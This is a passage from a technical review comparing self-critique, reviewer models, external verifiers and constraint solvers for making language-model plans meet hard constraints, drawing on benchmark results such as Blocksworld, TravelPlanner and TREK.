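The feedback rows for the two block and colouring tasks use only the first error. Scores aren't comparable between tasks, but within each row the model and the number of attempts are the same or nearly so. The newer results don't all favour feedback, so how recent a model is can't be the only thing that determines whether feedback helps. A developer who already has a verifier can test this for a particular task by running the loop with and without feedback on the same requests, with the same token budget. The choice affects how often the loop finds a valid plan and what it costs, but not the guarantee on accepted plans.

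## Can a model reliably check its own plans?

If a model could reliably check its own plans, nobody would have to turn the rules into code. GPT-4 could not check reliably in experiments by Stechly and colleagues, where it rejected nearly every valid graph colouring. But GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and later work with different prompts found self-critique much more useful.

### Who decides when to stop

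Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version of the experiment, the process stopped as soon as the model's answer matched an answer key. In the other, the model relied only on its own review.

| Model and test | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
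|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Huang and colleagues object to the design in the third column, under which the score can only rise, as in Reflexion's HotpotQA test. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a guesser that never repeats an answer would eventually get every question right under this design. The design also requires an answer key, and anyone who has the key doesn't need the model. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones.

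This objection is weaker for plans, because a verifier can determine when to stop without an answer key. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend using outside feedback, such as the results of running code, where it is available.

Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains from self-critique came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier study, the model had to write text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, self-critique raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement clearly in the first prompt raised the share to 81.8% without self-critique, and adding self-critique then lowered it to 75.1%.

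### Checking one action at a time

The best evidence for self-critique in planning comes from Google DeepMind. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, published their results in December 2025 but used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model received each problem in PDDL with 16 solved examples and wrote a plan. A second prompt then told the same model to go through the plan and do three things for each action:

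1. List the action's preconditions.
2. Test whether each one holds.
3. Apply the action and write down the resulting state.

The critique had to end with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. After a rejection, the model tried again with its earlier plans and critiques in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. VAL scored the final plan but gave the model no information.

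In one published example, the model rejected three of its own Blocksworld plans. It was right to reject the first, and correctly noted that a block had another on top, but wrongly added that the block wasn't on the table. The third plan reached the goal after six actions but then tried to pick up a block from the table when that block was on another one, and the model caught this error.

| Problems | One plan | Self-critique | VAL as the critic |
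|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% (89.3% with voting) | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% (37.8% with voting) | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid, a robot moving between rooms | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

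With voting, the model wrote five separate critiques and used the majority verdict. On Blocksworld with 3–5 blocks, voting nearly matched the true verifier, VAL. It also nearly matched VAL on Mystery Blocksworld, but the model solved only 37.3% of those problems even with VAL's feedback, so the limit was its ability to propose valid plans. Self-critique also helped other models on the 3–5 block problems, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B showed no gain on Blocksworld.

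These are large gains, but the starting point was low partly because of the prompt. It required the model to output only the plan, so the model couldn't work out the intermediate states before answering. The critique was its first chance to do so. The main results include no baseline that lets the planner reason first, and none that uses the same number of calls in some other way. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting the model reason, rather than from the critique itself. Reasoning models already reason before they answer, so self-critique could help them less.

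The two methods also offer different guarantees, despite their similar scores. When VAL is the critic, it has rejected every plan in the remaining 8.5%, so a service could withhold them. With self-critique and voting, 10.7% of the final plans were invalid. A service could withhold the ones the model had rejected, but it could not tell the wrongly approved ones from valid plans.

### Which instructions mattered

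Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critique prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 problems with 3–7 blocks. In every version, about 56% of the first plans were valid.

| Critique prompt | Valid final plans | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, 8 example critiques, 5 votes | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Full instructions, 8 example critiques, 2 votes | 84.5% | 12.2 |
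| Full instructions, 8 example critiques | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| Full instructions, no examples | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Also without the PDDL definition of the actions | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three-step instruction | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The removals in the table are cumulative. Removing the definition of the actions accounts for about 5 points of the fall from 79.5% to 64.0%, and then removing the three-step instruction accounts for another 10. Instructions to track the state after every action therefore made a large difference. The last prompt still included a general request to check the plan carefully with chain-of-thought, but this achieved almost nothing, since 57.5% is within the margin of error of the starting point.

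The weakest prompt seems to have failed because the model often approved invalid plans. Each round takes two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique, so an average of 3.4 calls per problem means most loops stopped very early. At most about 7% of the problems can have used all the rounds, yet 42.5% ended with an invalid plan. The model must therefore have approved an invalid plan in at least a third of all problems.

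Removing the definition caused only a small loss, but removing a company's own rules would probably cause a larger one. Blocksworld is a standard puzzle whose rules the model may well have learned in training. The model has no access to a particular shop's refund policy unless someone provides it.

### Why the earlier experiments looked worse

The Blocksworld experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues differed from this one in almost every respect:

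| | Valmeekam and colleagues | Bohnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 (2023) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (October 2024) |
| Notation | English | PDDL |
| Example plans in the planning prompt | 1 | 16 |
| Critique instructions | Check the plan, in any form | Preconditions, test, new state |
| Example critiques | None | 8 |
| Critiques per plan | 1 | 5, with a vote |
| Blocksworld score | 40% → 55% | 49.8% → 89.3% |
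| Score with VAL | 88% | 91.5% |

Bohnet and colleagues ran a further test that separates some of these differences. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a single example plan and used the critique templates from Stechly and colleagues, with the problems in either English or PDDL:

| Notation | Template | One plan | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Fixed format | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Chain-of-thought and fixed format | 20.3% | 29.7% |
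| PDDL | Fixed format | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Chain-of-thought and fixed format | 39.2% | 65.0% |

Self-critique added less than one point in English with the plain template, so the newer model alone was not enough to make it effective. Notation and chain-of-thought both helped, and much more together than separately. Gemini 1.5 Pro also started well below GPT-4's 40% in English, so the better results with PDDL aren't simply due to a stronger planner.

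The data can't show how much the rest contributed, because both the number of example plans and the critique instructions changed between the 65.0% here and the 85.5% in the main results. Nobody seems to have tested the new prompts on the 2023 version of GPT-4, so the effect of the model is also unknown.

The result has limited practical value because it depends on PDDL, and travel requests and company policies are usually written in English. A developer who translates them into PDDL to help the model check plans has already done most of the work needed to use VAL instead.

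### Mistakes that favour approval

Most of the remaining errors in Bohnet and colleagues' critiques were false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. This suggests that the model leans towards judging that a condition holds, because random slips would be more likely to produce the opposite pattern. For example, a 12-step Blocksworld plan can have 30 preconditions. A model that misjudged each one 1% of the time would wrongly reject about 26% of valid plans of that length ($1 - 0.99^{30}$). But it would rarely approve an invalid plan, because it would have to misjudge the precondition that fails.

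Repeated critiques reduce this problem somewhat. With two critiques, a plan passed only if both approved it, because a tied vote counted as a rejection. This raised the score from 79.7% to 84.5%, and three more critiques added almost nothing.

### A second model as reviewer

A different model might catch mistakes that the first one tends to miss. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Six models judged the same wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, and they were more likely to accept their own. The analysis controlled for how lenient each model was overall and how easy each error was to miss.

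For plans, Karthikeyan, Dehlan and colleagues (2025), in *LRPLAN*, had one model write a plan and another review and rewrite it. Both received advice that language models had drawn from up to ten training problems, with each attempt marked as pass or fail. These are the final pass rates on *TravelPlanner*'s 180 validation requests:

| Planner | No reviewer | Same model reviews | Reasoning model reviews |
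|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 15.6% | 17.8% (o3-mini) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% (DeepSeek-R1) |

Having the same model review its own plans did not change the final pass rate, while review by a reasoning model added four valid plans for GPT-4o and nine for DeepSeek-V3. So few extra plans are only weak evidence of a benefit. The reviewer also corrected some violations but introduced others. With o3-mini as the reviewer, the share of GPT-4o's plans that met every explicit constraint rose from 36.7% to 45.6%, but the share that met every commonsense constraint fell from 45.6% to 37.2%.

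On a second benchmark, TimeArena-Static, the model schedules household, cooking and laboratory tasks. When o3-mini reviewed GPT-4o's plans, the share of problems fully completed rose from 41.3% to 74.6%. However, o3-mini scored the same when it also wrote the first plan, so the gain may have come from o3-mini's skill as a planner. With the DeepSeek models, review lowered the share from 57.1% to 54.0%, a difference of two problems.

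More than three quarters of the *TravelPlanner* requests still ended without a valid plan, and the most common error was breaking the minimum-stay rule. Karthikeyan and colleagues advise anyone deploying the system to have an automated or human verifier check plans before users see them.

### When the model approves each action

A model can also review each action just before the agent carries it out, as a gate does. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tried this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller version of each. A second call to the same model had to approve every action first. The rules were in English, and a single action with an unmet precondition ended the task.

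None of the four models succeeded more often with this review than with plain ReAct. Actions with unmet preconditions ended 66% of the solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer had approved all of those actions in its runs. It also rejected enough proposals that 15.0% of the tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. The plain ReAct agents recognised 5 of 40 impossible tasks, and the agents with a reviewer recognised none.

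The reviewer had the record of earlier actions but couldn't look up the current state, which put it at a disadvantage compared with a program that stores the state. The agent could have looked up the state, though, and rarely did. These models are also old, and none is a reasoning model.

Nguyen (2026), in *VerAct*, found that having language models verify actions against safety limits, such as maximum medication doses and spending thresholds, cut performance by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the trouble to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. Checking a dose limit involves both time and arithmetic, since the checker has to know which doses fall within the period and add them up. In Nguyen's own system, the model proposes actions and symbolic rules verify them. Over 28,080 runs with four models, it succeeded 80.1% of the time and broke no constraints. Guardrails based on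 generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time, so putting the checks into code doesn't automatically make a system useful.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Bohnet and colleagues' experiment with the reasoning models of 2026. The closest test is in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which asked five newer models to review their answers once. One task was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause acts as a hard constraint, although SAT isn't a planning task.

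| Model | First answer | After one review | Right answers made wrong, as a share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 34.6% | 65.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 0% |

The models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, unlike the models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023. The type of task probably explains part of the difference. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. A model can check a SAT answer against each clause, but many other questions have no such definite test. Stav and colleagues found larger gains on tasks whose answers were easier to verify.

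This fits Bohnet and colleagues' finding that self-critique works best when the model has explicit rules to check one by one. But the SAT test included no comparison with a second independent attempt or a longer first answer, so it can't show that reviewing is the best use of the extra computation. The strongest model also had the least room to improve, because only 3% of its first answers were wrong.

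Reasoning models check their work without a separate prompt, although most of these checks change nothing. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), 85–95% of the rechecks in Qwen3-8B's reasoning confirmed an earlier step. Many of those steps were presumably right, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model accepts errors. Training can make the checks more accurate, even in small models, according to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026). But *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that agents working in a computer's command line nearly always verify their work and still miss many errors.

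To measure how often a current model wrongly approves plans under a particular set of rules, a developer can give it plans known to be invalid and count how many it approves. If it approves none of about 300 such plans, the developer can be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is below 1%. The test should include the model's own failed attempts, because those are the plans it will have to catch in use.

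## Should outside software check the plan or construct it?

A generate-and-test loop can only release plans that the model proposes. Alternatively, the model can only translate the request into formal constraints or code, leaving a solver to search for a plan.

### The trip as variables and constraints

A solver needs a set of decisions, the options for each one, and the conditions that the choices must meet together. The $900 trip has three decisions: the outbound flight $x$, the room $r$ and the return flight $y$. The rest of the request becomes two conditions:

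$$\text{dogs}(r) = \text{true}, \qquad \text{price}(x) + \text{price}(r) + \text{price}(y) \le 900$$

The rule about using only listed flights needs no condition of its own, because unlisted flights aren't among the options. With one outbound flight at $210, two rooms and two return flights, there are four possible trips:

| Room | Return flight | Total | Accepts dogs? | Within $900? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
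| $410 | $240 | $860 | No | Yes |
| $410 | $290 | $910 | No | No |
| $420 | $240 | $870 | Yes | Yes |
| $420 | $290 | $920 | Yes | No |

The solver returns the $870 trip. A program can easily list four trips, but ten flights each way, 20 rooms and three different dinners from 50 restaurants give 235 million combinations. General-purpose solvers avoid listing them all by working out which options each choice rules out. Once the solver has picked the $210 flight and the $420 room, for example, it can discard every return flight over $270 at once.

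A complete solver, which finds a plan whenever one exists, can also prove that no plan exists, which a generate-and-test loop can't do. Suppose the airline raises the $240 fare to $280. The cheapest trip with the dog now costs $910, so the solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable. Some solvers also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that can't all hold together. Here the core is the budget and the dog rule, since without the dog the traveller could take the $410 room and spend exactly $900. The traveller can then choose between going $10 over budget and leaving the dog at home.

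In *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026), a model writes a reusable planning program that returns nothing if it finds no plan within a time limit, which is 20 seconds by default. Because of the limit, an empty result could mean either that the task is impossible or that the search was too slow.

### A solver for travel requests in 2024

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, had language models translate *TravelPlanner* requests for Z3, a solver that handles logical conditions together with arithmetic. The model first wrote the constraints as steps in English, such as "the first journey is on day 0 and the last is on day 2". It then turned each step into Python:

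```
s.add(And(t_dates[0] == 0, t_dates[1] == 2))
```

Here `s` is the solver, `t_dates` holds the dates of the journeys, and `And` requires both conditions to hold. These were the outcomes on the 1,000 test requests:

| Method | Valid plan | Invalid plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct prompt | 4.4% | 95.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with Z3 | 90.2% | 1.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus with Z3 | 93.9% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
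| Mistral Large with Z3 | 67.8% | 2.1% | 30.1% |

All three models are long out of date. Still, with Z3 most failures left the traveller with no plan instead of an invalid one.

Hao and colleagues say their method is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists. Every request had a valid plan, yet even the best version returned no plan for 46 of them. The guarantee covers only the code the model wrote, and only if the solver has enough time. The 30-minute limit explains failures on 1.3% of requests, so most of the missing plans probably came from errors in translating requests into code. When GPT-4 first copied the details of each request into a fixed form, its score rose from 90.2% to 97.0% with the same solver.

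The solver doesn't account for all of the improvement from 4.4%. The researchers also wrote three worked examples by hand, with sample code for almost every kind of constraint, including rules that travellers never state, while the directly prompted GPT-4 had no similar help.

Another test used 39 impossible requests for international trips. GPT-4 read the solver's reasons why a request was impossible, looked up alternatives and suggested a change, such as a different destination. Simulated users accepted or refused the suggestion, and some refused to change one requirement, such as the budget. Within ten rounds, the system reached a workable trip in 78.6% of cases on average, compared with 63.7% when GPT-4 didn't see the reasons. Without a solver the figure was 25.2%, but that version had only one round.

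### Writing the solver once

The Z3 method needs new code for every request. Goh and colleagues built a system called SCOPE, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, in which the model writes reusable code from a single solved example. The model first separates the details that define the possible plans from those that rule plans out. It then writes three functions:

1. The *combination function* lists candidate plans.
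2. The *filter function* picks a candidate that meets every constraint.
3. The *deliver function* puts that plan into the required wording.

The example's known answer serves as a test. The combination function must list it, the filter must select it, and the final text must match it. In a task about visiting ten European cities, the model's first combination function started each stay the day after the previous one ended, but in the known answer a travel day counts towards both cities. The test exposed the mismatch, and the model corrected the code.

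For each later request, the model only fills in values such as cities and dates, and the fixed code does the rest. The table shows success rates with GPT-4o:

| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 23.6% | 4.9% | 50.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 31.5% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Thought of Search | 0.0% | 12.5% | 59.8% |
| CPMPy | 1.4% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
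| SCOPE | 93.1% | 87.1% | 100% |

On *TravelPlanner*, every method received the same extra rules, so this comparison is fairer than the one between Z3 and direct prompting. But SCOPE's advantage depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5, chain-of-thought came within about two points of SCOPE.

SCOPE delivered a plan for every *TravelPlanner* request, and 6.9% of its plans with GPT-4o were invalid. Goh and colleagues trace most of SCOPE's failures to the values the model fills in. In one Trip Planning request, flights ran from Manchester to Split but not back. GPT-4o followed the pattern of the example and recorded flights in both directions, so the code could have accepted a flight that didn't exist.

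The example also determines which constraints the functions check. When the Trip Planning example left out flight connections, the score fell from 87.1% to 28.1%, and when it left out fixed dates, the score was 74.4%. Using both incomplete examples together restored the score to 87.1%. If the example traveller had no pet, the filter might never check whether a room accepts dogs.

SCOPE doesn't reliably detect impossible requests either. The model wrote the published Trip Planning filter on the assumption that a valid plan exists. If there isn't one, the filter returns nothing and the deliver function crashes.

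### Why two other code-based methods failed

In *Thought of Search*, the model writes code that generates possible next steps and tests whether a plan is finished, and a search program uses that code to look for a plan. On *TravelPlanner* with GPT-4o, this method delivered plans for 65.2% of requests, but none was valid. With CPMPy, the model writes constraints for a general-purpose solver, and this approach delivered plans for 17.6% of requests.

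Goh and colleagues don't break these failures down by cause, but the delivery rates point to possible causes. A search program returns only plans that pass the test the model wrote, so the invalid plans from Thought of Search suggest that the model's code misstated the task. CPMPy's missing plans could come from code that didn't run or from constraints that contradicted each other.

Both methods had to work without human-written code or hints, whereas the older GPT-4 reached 90.2% in the Z3 experiments with the help of hand-written examples. The solver therefore matters less than the quality of the formal description it receives.

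SCOPE had no human-written code either. Its *TravelPlanner* score fell to 25.2% when the split between choices and constraints was removed, and to 53.6% without the step that cleans up the parameters and prunes the travel data. Without that step, there were too many combinations to list, so the code sampled at most 100,000 candidates, which would be fewer than one in 2,000 of the 235 million trips in the earlier example. Removing the test of the functions against the known answer made no difference on *TravelPlanner*, but it reduced the Trip Planning score to 0%.

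### Choosing among the model's own proposals

Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, give the solver a smaller job. The model still proposes the plans, and the solver chooses a path through them. The method dates from February 2026 and has five steps:

1. The model writes several plans.
2. It merges points where the plans reach the same situation, which turns them into a graph, and predicts what each action will cost.
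3. A solver picks the path with the highest predicted reward that fits the remaining budget.
4. The software restricts the model's output so that it can produce only the chosen action.
5. If the result differs from the prediction, the model proposes new plans from the new situation.

Merging lets the solver combine the good parts of different plans. Suppose one plan pairs a $210 outbound flight with a $290 return, and another pairs a $250 outbound flight with a $240 return. With the $420 room, they cost $920 and $910, so both are over budget. The solver can take the cheaper flight from each and build the $870 trip.

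The main analysis used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. With GPT-4.1-mini, ReAct solved 5% of puzzles, a method that writes a full plan before acting solved 17%, and TAPE solved 46%. ReAct deviated 8.3% of the time from the action it had just planned, and restricting the output eliminated that error.

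The solver itself contributed little in this test. When the language model chose the path instead, the score was 42%, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the restriction on actions lowered the score to 36%, and removing replanning lowered it to 38%.

TAPE also can't guarantee that the agent stays within a budget, because the solver relies on the model's cost predictions. If the model predicted $250 for a $290 fare, the solver could choose a trip that the traveller can't afford. The solver can't find a path that isn't in the graph, and asking the model for more plans doesn't necessarily help, since eight plans did worse than four. Jeong, Kim and Lee suggest that the model struggled to merge so many plans consistently. The method is most useful when nobody can list all the options in advance, but a hard budget would still need a gate to block purchases that exceed it.

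### Checking and constructing compared

| | Checking a proposed plan | Constructing a plan with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must formalise | The constraints | The constraints and all the available choices |
| Where translation errors enter | The checks and the values taken from the request | The same places, plus the description of the choices |
| Does it find a plan if one exists? | Only if the model proposes one | Yes, if the solver is complete, the translation is correct and there is enough time |
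| Cost per request | A model call for each attempt, plus cheap checks | Model calls for the translation, plus the search |

Checking a finished trip against its budget takes three prices, but a solver that constructs the trip needs the price of every flight and room it might choose, along with any other facts the constraints mention. Collecting this data is manageable with a fixed database but much harder when the options are scattered across the web.

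Leaving out a constraint can also do more damage when a solver constructs the plan than when a verifier checks it. If a verifier lacks a check, the model may still follow the rule because it has read the request, whereas a solver uses only the formal version. One test by Hao and colleagues was to pick ten different blocks with the highest total score. In two of 25 cases, GPT-4o's code didn't require the blocks to be different, so the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly.

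The case for having outside software construct the plan is strongest when the model can translate a problem far more reliably than it can solve it. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on block-stacking problems. When three models planned directly, all of them scored 20% or less at 30 blocks. When they instead translated the problems into PDDL for a planning program to solve, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% even at 100 blocks. However, the researchers supplied the definitions of the actions, so the model had to describe only the starting position and the goal. The planning program also ran out of time on larger problems, so a translation counted as a success if it matched the correct file, which means the 100% measures translation accuracy rather than plans found within a time limit.

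Weaker models made more translation errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score fell to 30% at 100 blocks. Of its faulty translations, 64% contained extra starting facts and 57% left out goals. A missing goal is especially risky because the solver can return a plan that looks complete but achieves only some of the goals. Translating one sentence at a time raised the score to 100%.

A one-sentence request about 10,000 blocks could also require tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. Jiang and colleagues had models write a short program to generate the PDDL. With this method, the best models solved every problem in a benchmark whose largest problems had 100 blocks, floors, locations or children.

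A separate check on the solver's plan can catch some errors in translating the rules into the solver's formal description, if the check's author works from the original rules rather than from that description.

The cost of constructing a plan with outside software depends largely on whether the code can be reused. With GPT-4, the Z3 method cost 74 cents and took about four minutes per request, two thirds of it spent writing code. SCOPE, which reuses its code, cost half a cent and took three seconds on *TravelPlanner* with GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was also much cheaper per token than GPT-4. Chain-of-thought with GPT-4o cost 0.7 cents per request, or about 2.2 cents per valid plan.

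SCOPE's figures exclude the work of building the functions, which is worthwhile only if they are reused for many similar requests. Its search can also be slow. On Meeting Planning it took 295 seconds per request, compared with 17 for chain-of-thought, probably because it had to compare many possible schedules.

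## How well do newer models meet constraints without outside checks?

On *TravelPlanner*, SCOPE's reusable solver code helped GPT-4o far more than it helped GPT-5. Much of the evidence for verifiers and solvers comes from models released before 2025, so it is a poor guide to how often newer models break rules in their prompts.

### *TravelPlanner* with every rule in the prompt

Goh and colleagues ran five models on the benchmark's 1,000 test requests. These are the final pass rates:

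| Model | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 21.8% | 25.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 23.6% | 31.5% | 93.1% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 66.5% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 91.7% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 91.2% | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The last three are reasoning models, which probably explains why asking GPT-5 to reason step by step changed so little. Reasoning can't fully explain the high scores, though, because o3 also reasons before it answers and a third of its direct answers failed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between chain-of-thought and SCOPE is only four requests, which could easily be chance.

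With GPT-5, the solver no longer finds many more valid plans than the model alone, but a sound final check would still have been useful. GPT-5 with chain-of-thought delivered a plan for all 1,000 requests, and 85 of those plans were invalid. About 51 of the invalid plans met every commonsense rule but broke one of the traveller's explicit constraints, which include the budget.

The prompts also made the task unusually clear. They contained the travel data, example plans and all eight extra rules, including how many people fit in a taxi. When Choi and colleagues tested a ReAct agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,000 requests, it passed only 19.5%. That agent had to find the data itself and wasn't told about the unusual rules. The two setups differ in other ways too, but a score above 90% clearly depends on more than the choice of model.

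Goh and colleagues also divided the requests into nine levels of difficulty, combining trips of three, five and seven days with three grades of constraint. An easy request mainly sets a budget for one traveller. A medium one adds a constraint such as a cuisine or a house rule, and a hard one adds transport preferences and several constraints at once. Prompting got worse as difficulty rose, most sharply with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while SCOPE declined only slightly at the hardest levels. If the levels are of similar size, a method that averages above 91% can have dropped steeply at only one or two of them.

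Prompting was less reliable on Trip Planning. GPT-5 got 83.3% of routes right with a direct prompt and 84.6% with chain-of-thought, compared with 89.5% for SCOPE. On Meeting Planning, GPT-5 scored 89.3% with a direct prompt and 93.2% with chain-of-thought, while SCOPE scored 100%.

### New problems for models and planning programs

*TravelPlanner* requests are short, and trips last at most a week. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) test models on much larger problems written in PDDL. They first posted the study in November 2025 and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

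The test used 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in *PlanBench*. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

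In a second version of the tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names with random strings. A planning program ignores names, so its results stay the same. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain, with Scorpion Maidu as the strongest of the three planning programs:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
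|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
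| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **All 360 tasks** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random names. GPT-5 came out four months later.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Someone who knew which of the three planning programs suited each domain could have solved 253 tasks. The totals therefore support the claim that the best model is competitive with these programs, but not that it is generally better.

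Some of the plans were long, including a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 wrote for the lift. If mistakes are independent, a model must make no more than about one mistake in 2,500 steps to have an even chance of writing a valid plan of that length. One long plan doesn't establish GPT-5's usual error rate, but models of GPT-4's generation struggled with plans of a dozen steps.

Memory of similar problems from training may have helped the models with some tasks, but it can't account for most of the result. Gemini's written reasoning gives some evidence. Even with random names, Gemini consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but it never recognised the other four domains. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

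### What remains of the claim that language models can't plan

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan, and the results at the time supported them. When Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 4% of the problems in one attempt. The claim is now false as a general statement about language models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 31 of 45 Blocksworld tasks with random names, many of them far larger than the problems given to GPT-4.

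The argument for a verifier holds whether or not that claim is true, because Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks (32%) unsolved. A classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing, but a language model that fails may return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one. Corrêa and colleagues don't report how often that happened, but they needed VAL to establish which plans were valid. A service that released every plan without checking could have delivered up to 115 invalid ones.

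The experiment also did not test planning with numbers, such as the $900 budget, or with timed actions. Any valid plan counted, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes an exception in one family of highly structured problems, where Gemini 3 Pro kept finding optimal plans at sizes where the classical planners failed.

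### Needs that the traveller leaves unsaid

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) shows how far a newer agent's score can fall when it has to find the data and work out some of the rules. The benchmark has 800 travel tasks built on an artificial database of flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. Of these tasks, 533 have a valid plan and 267 are impossible. Agents search the database with at most 15 tool calls, and a fixed program scores the result.

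GPT-5.6 was the best of 15 agents and produced a fully valid plan for 46.2% of the possible tasks. Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%, and the median was 6.6%.

Most of GPT-5.6's failures involved needs that the request implied but didn't state. A request can mention up to three types of traveller, such as elderly people or a family with children, and the scorer checks for certain facilities when it does. GPT-5.6 missed at least some of these in 53.7% of the tasks where they applied. It met each of the other requirements, including the budget, at least 86.7% of the time. A verifier wouldn't catch the missing facilities unless someone had already listed the required ones, and a developer could also put that list in the prompt.

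Even if the scorer had ignored unstated needs, at most 86.3% of the plans could have passed, because the others scheduled visits outside opening hours or left too little time for travel. That error rate would still be too high for a hard constraint. Qi and colleagues gave the agents a free tool that applied the same travel-time rule as the scorer, but the agents did not have to use it for every journey, and 13.3% of GPT-5.6's plans broke the rule.

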